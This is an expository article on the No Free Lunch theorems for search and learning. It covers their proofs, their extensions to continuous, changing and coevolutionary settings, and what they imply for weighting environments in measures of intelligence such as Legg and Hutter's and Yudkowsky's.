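# No Free Lunch theorems and the weighting of environments in intelligence measures

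## Scoring one system across many problems

The No Free Lunch theorems are mathematical results about search and learning. The best known, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concerns methods that look for the best item in a set by trying items one at a time. All such methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. A method that beats blind guessing on some problems does worse than blind guessing on others, and the losses exactly cancel the gains.

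The result bears on the much older goal of measuring with a single number how capable a person, an animal or a machine is. Such a number combines results on many tasks, so it requires a decision about how much each task counts. If weighting all tasks equally gives every candidate the same score, then any measure that separates more capable candidates from less capable ones must weight tasks unequally, and that choice has to be justified.

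### A row of boxes

A player faces seven closed boxes, each holding between 1 and 7 coins. The player may open three and keep the coins from whichever of them holds the most. Each way of filling the boxes is a *problem*. In general, a problem, or objective function, assigns a value to each candidate solution, and the aim is to find a candidate with as high a value as possible. Here the candidates are the boxes, and a box's value is the number of coins in it.

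An *optimizer* is a rule that chooses the next candidate to try from the candidates and values already seen. For example, Sweep opens boxes 1, 2 and 3, whatever they hold. Climber opens box 4 and then box 5. If box 5 holds more than box 4, it opens box 6 next; otherwise it opens box 3. Climber makes sense if full boxes tend to be next to other full boxes. Comparing the two also requires a *performance measure*, a rule that turns the values an optimizer has seen into a grade. The grade here is the number of coins in the best box opened.

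The table gives the grades on three problems, then the overall scores under three different sets of weights.

| Problem | Coins in boxes 1 to 7 | Sweep | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Falling | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Scattered | 4, 1, 6, 2, 7, 5, 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Score, all problems equal | | 5.33 | 6.00 |
| Score, Falling counts double | | 5.75 | 5.75 |
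| Score, Falling counts triple | | 6.00 | 5.60 |

A *weighting* gives each problem a number for how much it counts, and these weights sum to 1. An optimizer's *cross-domain score* is the sum of its grades, each multiplied by the weight of its problem. Climber's score minus Sweep's is three times the weight of Rising, plus the weight of Scattered, minus twice the weight of Falling. With the grades fixed, the choice of weights therefore determines which optimizer scores higher.

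The weights can change the ranking only because each optimizer wins on some problem. If Climber had done at least as well as Sweep on all three problems, no weighting could have put it behind. When the list includes every possible problem, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that any two optimizers whose grades differ at all must each beat the other on some problem, so some weighting can put either one behind.

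Much of what people count as intelligent behaviour is more interactive than opening boxes. An *environment* is an interactive problem that returns an observation and a reward after each action an agent takes. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the idea with a Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins the two coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the winnings are the reward.

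With two fair coins, one head shows half the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average and a player who always guesses 2 earns 25. If the coins are loaded so that each lands heads 80% of the time, two heads show in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%, so the player who always guesses 2 earns twice as much as the other. The ranking of these two players again depends on how the two environments are weighted: the one who guesses 1 comes out ahead only if the fair coins get more than about 56% of the weight. A third player, who watches the coins and adjusts, can do nearly as well as the better of the two in either environment, but loses some rounds early on.

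### Two definitions of intelligence that need a weighting

Legg and Hutter arrived at the idea of environments by collecting definitions of human intelligence, including ones by the psychologists Alfred Binet, who built the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard. The definitions disagree on much, but most describe an individual who deals with something outside itself, succeeds or fails at some goal there, and has to learn because it could not foresee everything. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

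The words "wide range" exclude specialized systems. In their chess example, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

Legg and Hutter's definition treats goals as part of the environment. Nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine, so Legg and Hutter do what trainers do and reward the behaviour they want. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so a different goal is just a different environment. This keeps the definition simple, but it also means that every judgement about which goals matter has to be made through the choice and weighting of environments.

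Makers of human intelligence tests have always had to choose how to weight different abilities. Wechsler thought Binet's tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and so disadvantaged deaf people and people tested in a second language. He added non-verbal problems, which in effect changed the weights, and he wanted results reported by area as well as overall. Legg and Hutter note that cultures value different abilities, which may make an objective comparison impossible. They call the weighting of different areas a "fundamental" problem that also arises in any formal definition of machine intelligence.

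The choice of tasks matters less for people, because their scores on different mental tasks correlate positively, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman named the *g* factor. Someone who does well on one reasonable mix of tasks usually does well on another. Machines' scores need not correlate this way. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and arithmetic items, which once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. A test that weighted those items heavily would rank a calculator above most people.

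Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, approached the matter from the side of outcomes in a series of blog posts. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from the observation that almost every way of arranging the atoms of a car fails to give a car. A process that reliably produces one must be hitting a very small target, and the smallness of the target can serve as a measure of the process. To compute it, list all possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of the process, and count how many are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. *Optimization power* is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

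$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Optimization power is measured in bits. Yudkowsky's example is a one-in-a-million target, which takes 20 bits to hit (2 to the power 20 is 1,048,576). In the row of boxes, Climber finds the box with 6 coins on Rising. Two of the seven boxes are at least that good, so Climber scores log₂(7/2), or 1.81 bits. Sweep finds 3 coins, and five boxes are at least that good, so it scores log₂(7/5), or 0.49 bits.

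Bits are attractive as a common unit because the rarity of a result is a pure number in any domain, whereas coins, chess positions and engine designs cannot be added together. But the choice of scale can change a ranking, much as the choice of weights can. If the table is regraded in bits and Falling counts double, Sweep scores 1.98 bits and Climber 1.76, although the two are level at 5.75 coins. The logarithm rewards a perfect hit more than a near miss, and Sweep's perfect hit is on the problem with double weight. The formula also contains its own weighting, since counting outcomes treats all of them as equally likely in the absence of any optimizer. Where that is a poor description, Yudkowsky allows for another measure over the outcomes.

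Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from raw optimization power. An optimizer that opened all seven boxes would score the maximum of 2.81 bits every time, and a commenter on his post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) pointed out that exhaustive search is usually the best method if effort isn't counted. To correct for this, Yudkowsky divides optimization power by the resources used. He also requires intelligence to carry over from one domain to the next, and the post ends with the formula "'Intelligence' is efficient cross-domain optimization." In the comments, he told a reader that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain.

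Other readers gave reasons for that caution. One imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account by chance. He can now bring about results that Einstein cannot, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another compared a rule that can only climb a single hill with a rule that finds the highest peak in a mountain range. On a single hill, both reach the top and score the same number of bits, so they differ only when their scores are averaged over a class of landscapes. That is a good argument for the cross-domain part of the definition, but an average needs weights, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include any because it grades one outcome in one domain.

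Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat the two approaches as closely related and label Legg and Hutter's sentence the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The approaches are indeed related, since "wide range" and "cross-domain" both call for a score over many environments, but neither phrase specifies how much each environment counts.

### Why equal weights look neutral

The obvious way to combine a system's scores on many problems is to weight them equally, which seems to avoid any choice about which problems matter more. An examiner with no reason to prefer one question to another gives each the same marks, and a tester who knows nothing about which environments a system will face seems to be in the same position.

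Equal weights are not neutral on a finite list that someone has drawn up. For example, we can add two near-copies of Falling to the three problems above, one with the coins of boxes 6 and 7 swapped and one with the coins of boxes 5 and 6 swapped. Sweep still gets 7 on each and Climber still gets 5. Equal weights over these five problems give 6.00 to Sweep and 5.60 to Climber, the same result as counting Falling three times. Splitting one kind of problem into more entries gives that kind more weight, and leaving a problem off the list gives it a weight of zero.

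One could try to remove the author's influence by including every possible problem. There are 7 to the power 7, or 823,543, ways to put between 1 and 7 coins in each of seven boxes. With all of them weighted equally, Sweep, Climber and a player who opens three boxes at random each average 40/7 coins, about 5.71. This weighting is completely neutral, but the resulting score cannot be used to distinguish one optimizer from another.

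Equal weighting does not work for environments in general. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many. Giving each the same positive weight makes the total weight infinite, while giving each a weight of zero makes every system score zero. They conclude that "we must weight some environments higher than others", and then ask how.

Can a cross-domain score rank systems without favouring some environments? If not, is any way of favouring them better justified than the others?

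### The idea before 1997

David Hume described a version of this difficulty in 1739–40, when he argued that however often people have seen two things occur together, this gives them no reason to infer anything about cases beyond their experience. In machine learning, the point can be shown by counting. Suppose a program has to sort eight objects into two groups and has seen the right answer for five. Eight rules agree with those five answers, and for any one of the remaining objects, four of the eight put it in the first group and four in the second, so the data alone cannot determine where it belongs. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner needs some ground for preferring one rule to another besides its fit with the examples.

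Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal degree of bad performance in others. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepted the proof but objected that Schaffer had added up performance over all the things there are to learn without regard to how probable each one is, and that such a sum matters "only in a uniformly random universe". Critics have raised this objection to such results ever since. The dispute is about weights, and the 1995 paper was right that the mathematics alone does not settle it.

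Wolpert proved results for learning in 1992 and 1994 and, with Macready, for optimization in 1995, according to a chronology by English (2001) that Martin Sewell quotes on his web page *No Free Lunch Theorems*. Wolpert's 1996 paper on learning concerns errors on cases outside the training set, the only cases that test whether a program has learned anything general. When the data contain no noise and algorithms are scored by their rate of wrong classifications, all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and how well a given algorithm does depends on how closely its guesses match the true probabilities of the possible rules. Sewell comments that this "calls the whole of science into question". That goes too far unless one also believes that all possible rules are equally probable, which the critics of 1995 denied.

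Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper extended the equivalence from learning to search. Its result applies to optimizers that search a finite set of candidates and, like Sweep and Climber, never try the same candidate twice.

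## The No Free Lunch theorem for optimization and its proof

Let $X$ be a finite set of candidates and $Y$ a finite set of possible values. A problem $f$ assigns one value from $Y$ to each candidate in $X$, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ problems, where the bars denote the size of a set. An optimizer that makes $m$ tries ends up with a record of the $m$ values it saw, in order. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write this record as $d_m^y$. They proved that for any two optimizers A and B, any number of tries and any record,

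$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, A) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, B)$$

The sum runs over all problems, and $P(d_m^y \mid f, m, A)$ is the probability that A produces this record in $m$ tries on problem $f$. If A leaves nothing to chance, the probability is 1 or 0, and the sum simply counts the problems on which A produces the record. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015), in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, write the theorem for such optimizers as an equality between two counts:

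$$\bigl|\{f : A^m(f) = y\}\bigr| = \bigl|\{f : B^m(f) = y\}\bigr|$$

Here $A^m(f)$ is A's record after $m$ tries on $f$, and $y$ is any list of $m$ values. In words, any two optimizers produce a given record on the same number of problems.

A performance measure depends only on the record, so two optimizers that produce each record equally often also receive each score equally often. This is true whether the score is the best value in the record, the sum of the values or any other function of the record. The theorem therefore implies that all optimizers have the same distribution of scores, not just the same average.

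This is why an optimizer that gains an advantage on some problems must lose it on the rest. An algorithm that does better in tests is worse only on the problems outside the test set, and over all problems together it performs the same as any other. Strauss and Balasubramanian overstate this result in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, when they tell anyone who claims a better algorithm based on tests that "you are actually proving it's worse".

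### Eight problems on three candidates

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 problems. Optimizer A tries a and then b. Optimizer B also starts with a, then tries c if the value of a is 1 and b if it is 0.

| Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
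| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible records appears twice in A's column and twice in B's. Both optimizers find a 1 within two tries on six of the eight problems. An optimizer that tries c and then b also succeeds on six, but it fails on a different pair.

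A and B differ on only two problems. If the grade is the sum of the two values, B gets 2 and A gets 1 when a and c hold the 1s, and the grades are reversed when a and b hold them. B's rule for responding to observed values is more complex than A's, but this gives it no advantage under equal weights.

### The proof

Consider an optimizer that leaves nothing to chance, and choose any record $y_1, \dots, y_m$. On which problems does the optimizer produce it?

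The optimizer has no data before its first try, so it starts with the same candidate $x_1$ on every problem. Its rule chooses each later candidate using only the candidates and values from earlier tries, so $y_1$ determines $x_2$, then $y_1$ and $y_2$ determine $x_3$, and so on. The record therefore determines the whole list of candidates $x_1, \dots, x_m$, which are all different because the optimizer never repeats a try.

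It follows that the optimizer produces the record on exactly those problems where $f(x_1) = y_1$, $f(x_2) = y_2$, and so on up to $f(x_m) = y_m$. These conditions settle the values of $m$ candidates and leave the other $|X| - m$ free to take any value in $Y$. The number of such problems is

$$|Y|^{|X|-m}$$

This number depends on the sizes of the two sets and on the number of tries, but not on the optimizer, which proves the theorem. In the example above it is 2³⁻², or 2, the number of times each record appears in the table.

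In the game with seven boxes of 1 to 7 coins, each record of three openings comes from 7⁴, or 2,401, of the 823,543 ways to fill the boxes. Opening three boxes by any rule is therefore equivalent to rolling a fair seven-sided die three times. The chance that all three rolls are at most $k$ is $(k/7)^3$, so the best of the three averages 40/7, or about 5.71, for every player.

The same counting explains why no rule for choosing the next candidate can help. After an optimizer has tried $k$ candidates, $|Y|^{|X|-k}$ problems fit the values it has seen. For any untried candidate and any value, exactly $|Y|^{|X|-k-1}$ of these problems give that candidate that value. So if all problems have equal weight, the next candidate takes each value with probability $1/|Y|$, whichever untried candidate the optimizer picks and whatever values it has seen.

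Wolpert and Macready's own proof is by induction on the number of tries. They split the sum over problems into a part for the candidates already tried and a part for the rest, and show that if records of length $m$ come up equally often for all optimizers, so do records of length $m+1$. In his lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) finds this proof needlessly complicated and calls the theorem "almost trivial". He thinks the hard part is deciding what to conclude from the theorem.

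### Optimizers that use chance

Many practical methods make random choices. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, alter their best candidates at random and keep the alterations that work. Toussaint's proof covers these methods directly. Write "past" for all the candidates and values seen before try $t$. The probability that the next value is $y_t$ is a sum over the untried candidates $x$:

$$P(y_t \mid \text{past}, A) = \sum_{x} P(f(x) = y_t \mid \text{past})\; P(x \mid \text{past}, A)$$

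The first factor is the chance that candidate $x$ has the value $y_t$. By the argument above, it is $1/|Y|$ for every untried candidate under equal weights, so it can move outside the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities with which A picks each candidate, and they add up to 1. The next value is therefore $y_t$ with probability $1/|Y|$, however A distributes its choices.

For example, suppose optimizer C tries a and then tosses a coin to choose between b and c. It produces the record 1, 1 every time on the problem where all three values are 1, and half the time on each of the two problems where only a and one other candidate have the value 1. The total is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, the same as for A and B. Blind random search also chooses candidates at random, so it matches every other method on average.

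### Why climbing hills ties with descending them

A hill-climbing method moves from its current candidate to the neighbour with the highest value, while a hill-descending method moves to the neighbour with the lowest. Anyone looking for a maximum would expect the climber to do better on the whole, and Wolpert and Macready chose this comparison to show how far the theorem departs from intuition.

The row of boxes illustrates the tie. Descender opens boxes 4 and 5, as Climber does, but then opens box 3 where Climber would open box 6, and box 6 where Climber would open box 3. On Rising, Climber finds 6 coins and Descender finds 5. On Falling, Climber finds 5 and Descender finds 4.

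For any way of filling the boxes, swapping the contents of boxes 3 and 6 leaves boxes 4 and 5 unchanged, so each player makes the same third choice as before but finds what the other would have found. In the rising row, for example, the swap gives Descender 6 coins and Climber 5. Every problem has such a partner (or is its own partner, if boxes 3 and 6 hold the same amount), so each of Climber's wins corresponds to an equal win for Descender.

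Climbing works well when full boxes tend to be next to other full boxes, but few of the 823,543 fillings are like that. In most of them, finding more coins in box 5 than in box 4 doesn't help predict what is in box 6.

A fair comparison also has to count every function evaluation. A hill climber that checks four neighbours before taking one step has used four evaluations, because the values of the neighbours it rejected are part of its record.

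### Infinitely many candidates

Wolpert and Macready assume that the sets of candidates and values are finite. They note that this is always true on a digital computer, which stores a number in 32 or 64 bits. But designers often think of the quantities they adjust, such as the angle of a wing, as continuous, with infinitely many possible settings.

Auger and Teytaud argued in 2010 that on continuous domains the theorem fails and some optimizers are better than others on average. Alabert and colleagues agree with the result but found a gap in its proof, where the randomness of the problem is confused with the randomness of the algorithm. They also showed that all optimizers can still tie on an infinite domain. Suppose the candidates are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and each one's value is an independent draw from the same distribution. An untried candidate's value is then independent of everything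 seen, as in the finite case, so all optimizers tie. Such a problem is strange, however. If the draws come from a bell curve, then with probability 1 the values have no upper or lower limit, so there is no best candidate.

Auger and Teytaud exclude these cases by requiring the random problem to be *measurable*, which roughly means that its average value over an interval is well defined. Alabert and colleagues worked out how much this condition rules out. If all optimizers tie, the values of every pair of distinct candidates must have the same correlation, because one optimizer could start with one pair and another optimizer with a different pair. If the problem is measurable and its values have finite variance, the correlation between two candidates' values must approach 1 as the candidates get closer together. Both can hold only if the correlation is 1 for every pair. This leaves only problems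 where all candidates have, in effect, the same value, so that optimizers tie trivially.

Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, objects that measurability is an artificial constraint. He and two colleagues had extended the theorem to candidate sets of any size, for any collection of problems that contains all the reshufflings of each of its members. Alabert and colleagues reply that Vose defines a tie between optimizers over a set of problems, while they define it over a set together with probabilities. Their example is a problem whose value at each point is set by a fair coin toss, except at one point where the coin is biased. Every combination of heads and tails is still possible, but an optimizer that starts at the biased point has different odds from one that starts elsewhere.

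Both sides can be mathematically right, and the choice between them depends on which random problems are worth considering. For practical problems, Auger and Teytaud's condition seems more natural, because almost any continuous quantity that engineers measure changes little when its inputs change little. Toussaint adds that the core of the theorem still holds under this condition. If only nearby candidates carry information about each other, an optimizer that always keeps its tries far apart learns nothing from them about where to look next, as in the finite case.

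*Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) cites a more concrete result by Auger and Teytaud, an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a smooth two-dimensional bowl in four steps. This is weaker evidence, because the original theorem allows an optimizer to do very well on one problem, and only a better average over all problems would contradict it.

### Repeated tries

Real search methods often return to candidates they have already tried, because they keep no full list of them. Wolpert and Macready therefore count only distinct tries. If repeats counted, the tie would disappear. On the eight problems above, an optimizer that tries candidate a twice finds a 1 on only four, while A and B find one on six.

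Repeats can also be an advantage. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a player chooses among several machines with unknown payouts and wants the largest total winnings. In a later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem need not apply there, since a player can return to a machine that pays well. Suppose the grade in the eight problems is the sum of two values. Trying two different candidates gives an average of 1, while an optimizer that tries a, repeats it after a 1 and moves to b after a 0 averages 1.25. In an earlier draft of that paper, Wolpert and Macready concede that repeats can help, and explain that banning them isolates how well algorithms choose new points.

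### Knowledge from outside the samples

The theorem covers optimizers that learn about a problem only by trying candidates, often called *black-box* methods. An optimizer that could read the problem's definition would find a 1 with a single try on seven of the eight problems, while a black-box optimizer finds a 1 on four.

Wolpert and Macready name branch and bound as a method that falls outside their definition. To find the shortest route through a set of cities, for example, it builds routes one leg at a time and drops a partial route once it is longer than the best complete route so far. This can rule out thousands of routes that start the same way without evaluating any of them. The method works because the length of a route is the sum of its legs, which the optimizer's designer knew in advance.

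### Problems that change during the search

In the basic theorem, the problem stays the same while the optimizer works on it. Wolpert and Macready also proved a version for problems that change between tries. If all reversible ways the problem can change have equal weight, all optimizers perform equally well on average on every try after the first.

If a problem changes over time in a known way, some optimizers can do better than others even when all starting problems count equally. Suppose the seven boxes form a ring, and after each opening the contents of every box move one place to the right. A player who also moves one place to the right each time finds the same coins three times, and the largest amount found averages 4. A player who moves to the left finds the coins from three different boxes, which raises that average to 5.71.

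### Grades that depend on unseen values

The proof assumes that the grade depends only on the values the optimizer observed. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready study a natural case where this assumption fails. In *self-play*, a program practises a game against opponents its designer controls, then picks a champion strategy to face an opponent the designer does not control. They grade the champion by its worst possible result, which may come from a reply that never occurred during practice.

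Their smallest example has two strategies for the player, two replies for the opponent, and a payoff of ½ or 1 for each of the four combinations, which makes sixteen possible payoff tables. The program gets two practice games. It can play strategy 1 against both replies, or play each strategy once. It then chooses the strategy with the best expected worst-case payoff.

Averaged over all sixteen payoff tables, a champion chosen without practice scores 0.625. One practice game with each strategy raises the average to 0.688, and testing both replies to strategy 1 instead raises it to 0.719. A single payoff of ½ shows that a strategy's worst result is ½, but showing that its worst result is 1 requires testing both replies, which only the last method does. That method keeps strategy 1 if both replies give a payoff of 1 and otherwise switches to strategy 2. There are free lunches in this example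 because some methods have higher average scores than others, even though every table has equal weight.

The advantage of testing one strategy against every reply grows with the size of the game. Wolpert and Macready derived formulas for games with $l$ strategies and $l$ replies, assuming $l$ practice games and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For $l = 10$, the average score is 0.091 without practice, 0.100 with one practice game per strategy, and 0.123 when all the practice games test a single strategy. For very large games, testing a single strategy scores about 37% more than no practice, while one game per strategy adds almost nothing.

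These are averages, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that one algorithm is superior "for all possible joint payoff functions". In the paper's simulations, the exhaustive method did at least as well as the other on between about 62% and 74% of payoff tables, and worse on the rest.

Optimizers can still perform equally on average when their grade depends on values they haven't seen. Toussaint's example is *regret*, which measures how far the values an optimizer saw fall short of the best value in the problem, even if the optimizer never found that best value. The average best value over all problems is the same for every optimizer, and so is the average of the values seen, so average regret is also the same.

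Wolpert and Macready also think that the theorem still applies to ordinary biological evolution, because it involves no champion chosen for a final contest. They assume that the evolving combinations of strategies never recur, which they consider a reasonable approximation.

### Computing time

All these comparisons count tries and ignore the time and memory an optimizer needs to choose them. That suits problems where each try takes a lot of time or money, such as building and testing a prototype. When tries are quick and easy, the time and memory used to choose them can matter more.

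Under equal weights, the simplest method has the advantage once computing time is counted. Suppose Climber's comparisons take so long that it opens only two of the seven boxes in the time another player opens three. Its average falls from 5.71 coins to 5.14, and the comparisons do nothing to offset the loss.

### Differences that survive the theorem

Of two optimizers with the same average performance, one might win rarely but by a wide margin, while the other wins often by a narrow one. Wolpert and Macready use the term *head-to-head minimax distinction* for cases where one optimizer beats the other by some margin on at least one problem, and the other never wins by that much.

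Their example has three candidates, a, b and c, with values 1, 2 or 3. Optimizer P starts at a. It moves to b if it finds a 1 or a 2, and to c if it finds a 3. Optimizer Q starts at b. It moves to a if it finds a 1, and to c if it finds a 2. The performance measure is contrived. A record with a 2 and a 3 scores 2, a record with a 1 and a 2 scores 0, and any other record scores 1.

If a, b and c hold 1, 2 and 3 in that order, P finds 1 and 2 and scores 0, while Q finds 2 and 3 and scores 2. P never scores 2 when Q scores 0. To score 2, P must find a 2 and a 3. If it finds the 2 first, the 3 is at b, where Q starts, and a record containing a 3 cannot score 0. If P finds the 3 first, the 3 is at a and the 2 is at c. Q then finds a 3 if b holds 3, or if b holds 1, because it moves from there to a. If b holds 2, Q moves to c and finds another 2, which does not score 0 either.

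They don't specify what Q does after a 3. If it moves to a, then over all 27 problems Q wins by two points once and by one point three times, P wins by one point five times, and the other 18 are ties. The totals are equal, as they must be. P wins more often, but Q never loses by more than one point, so someone who mainly wants to avoid a heavy defeat has a reason to choose Q.

Distinctions of this kind arise only if the two optimizers try some of the same candidates. Wolpert and Macready proved that if their tries never overlap, as with two hill climbers that start far apart and take few steps, every pattern of wins for one is matched by the reverse pattern for the other. Overlap alone isn't sufficient, since Climber and Descender share two boxes and still mirror each other exactly. Wolpert and Macready did not know how common the asymmetric pairs are, or whether adding chance to an optimizer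 improves or worsens its record in such contests.

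## Which weightings of problems make all optimizers equal

All optimizers perform equally well on average when every problem has the same weight, and some unequal weightings have the same effect. Suppose the values of three candidates a, b and c are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Write 011 for the problem where a has the value 0 and b and c have the value 1. The problem 111 then has a weight of 0.729, each problem with two 1s has 0.081, each problem with one 1 has 0.009, and 000 has 0.001. Despite these unequal weights, an untried candidate has the value 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the optimizer has seen, so it makes no difference which one the optimizer tries next. Wolpert and Macready noted in their 1997 paper that every weighting where all values are drawn independently from one distribution gives no free lunch.

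Optimizers no longer perform equally when the weights favour problems whose high values are in particular places. A 2001 theorem gives the exact condition for equal performance when a limited set of problems is weighted equally, and a 2004 theorem gives it for any weights.

### Sets of problems closed under permutation

A tester who cares only about some problems can list those, give them equal weight and ignore the rest. If the list contains a single problem, there is a free lunch, because an optimizer that happens to start with the best candidate beats one that doesn't. All optimizers still tie on some longer lists, namely those that include every reshuffling of each problem they contain.

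In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that all optimizers tie on a set of equally weighted problems, under every performance measure, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed under permutation if it contains every reshuffling of each of its members, where reshuffling a problem reassigns its values among the candidates. The reshufflings of 001 are 001, 010 and 100, and the only reshuffling of 111 is 111 itself. The set {001, 010, 100} is therefore closed, and it stays closed if we add 111. The set {001, 010} is not closed, because 100 is missing.

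Jansen's (2012) lecture slides, *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*, briefly prove both directions. For the "if" direction, take a closed set and two deterministic optimizers, A and B. Run A on a problem $f$ from the set until it has tried every candidate. Then build a problem $f'$ for B from the same values. Put the first value A saw at the candidate B tries first. B's rule then determines its next candidate, so put A's second value there. Continue until all the values are placed. B now sees the same values on $f'$, in the same order, as A saw on $f$. Since $f'$ is a reshuffling of $f$, it is also in the set.

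For example, in the earlier table of eight problems, B tries c before b if a has the value 1 and otherwise does the same as A. On 110, A gets the values 1, 1, 0. B gets the same values in the same order only on 101, where a and c have the value 1 and b has the value 0.

Different problems have different partners, because a complete record determines the problem that produced it. The construction therefore matches the problems in the set one to one, and every record comes up as often for B as for A. A randomized optimizer is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so it ties with them too.

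For the "only if" direction, suppose the set contains $f$ but not $g$, a reshuffling of $f$. Let A try all the candidates in a fixed order, and let B try them in the fixed order that gives it the same record on $g$ as A gets on $f$. The performance measure gives 1 for that record and 0 for any other. A scores 1 only on $f$, so its average is one divided by the number of problems in the set. B scores 1 only on $g$, which is not in the set, so its average is 0.

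For instance, the set {000, 001, 011, 111} contains 001 but not 100. Suppose an optimizer scores 1 on a problem if it sees the values 1, 0, 0 in that order, and 0 otherwise. An optimizer that tries c, then b, then a sees them on 001, so it averages ¼ over the set. An optimizer that tries a, then b, then c would see them only on 100, so it averages 0.

This performance measure is artificial, since nobody would grade an optimizer by whether it produced one particular list of values. The theorem guarantees that some measure separates some pair of optimizers on any set that isn't closed, but it doesn't guarantee that a useful measure will.

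### Block-uniform weightings

Two problems belong to the same *block* if they contain the same values the same number of times, so each is a reshuffling of the other. The eight problems on a, b and c fall into four blocks: 000 alone, the three problems with one 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. A closed set consists of whole blocks.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to arbitrary weights. They proved that all optimizers tie under every performance measure if and only if the weighting is *block-uniform*, meaning that any two problems in the same block have the same weight:

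$$h_f = h_g \;\Rightarrow\; p(f) = p(g)$$

Here $p(f)$ is the weight of problem $f$, and $h_f$ is its *histogram*, the number of candidates with each value. Weights can differ between blocks by any amount. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) credits several other researchers, including Matthew Streeter and Thomas English, with independent proofs.

The proof adds up the total weight of the problems on which an optimizer A produces a given record $y$ in $m$ tries, one block at a time:

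$$\sum_{f} p(f)\,\bigl[A^m(f)=y\bigr] \;=\; \sum_{h} p_h\,\bigl|\{f \in B_h : A^m(f)=y\}\bigr|$$

The square bracket is 1 if A's record on $f$ is $y$ and 0 otherwise, $B_h$ is the block of problems with histogram $h$, and $p_h$ is the weight of each problem in that block. Every block is closed under permutation, so by the 2001 theorem the count on the right is the same for all optimizers, and therefore so is the total. If two problems $f$ and $g$ in one block have different weights, the two fixed-order optimizers from the earlier proof get different scores, because A scores $p(f)$ and B scores $p(g)$.

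The table compares two optimizers by whether they find a 1 within two tries, under two weightings of the eight problems. One weighting is block-uniform. The other gives equal weight to the four problems whose values never decrease from a to b to c.

| Problem | a then b finds a 1 | c then b finds a 1 | Block-uniform weight | Weight on non-decreasing problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.25 |
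| 001 | no | yes | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 010 | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | no | 0.2 | 0 |
| 011 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 101 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 110 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 111 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the block-uniform weighting, every optimizer, including these two, finds a 1 with probability 0.7. Two tries always find a 1 on problems with two 1s, which contributes 0.3. Any optimizer misses the 1 on exactly one of the three problems with a single 1, so that block contributes 0.4. The problem 000 contributes nothing.

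Trying c and then b succeeds on three of the four non-decreasing problems, while trying a and then b succeeds on two. No search order can succeed on more than three, because 000 contains no 1. Of the other four problems, a then b succeeds on all four and c then b on three, so the two orders tie over all eight.

A block-uniform weighting can contain a lot of information about which values occur, but none about where they are. Suppose a player knows that the seven boxes hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 coins in some order, and that all 5,040 orders are equally likely. The best of three boxes then averages 6 coins for every player, compared with 5.71 when every filling is equally likely. The Rising, Falling and Scattered problems all belong to this block. Giving weight to only these three of the 5,040 orders is not block-uniform, so Sweep and Climber could score differently on them.

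### What an optimizer can learn

*Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. All optimizers perform equally well under every performance measure if and only if, whatever the results so far, for any given value, all untried candidates are equally likely to have it.

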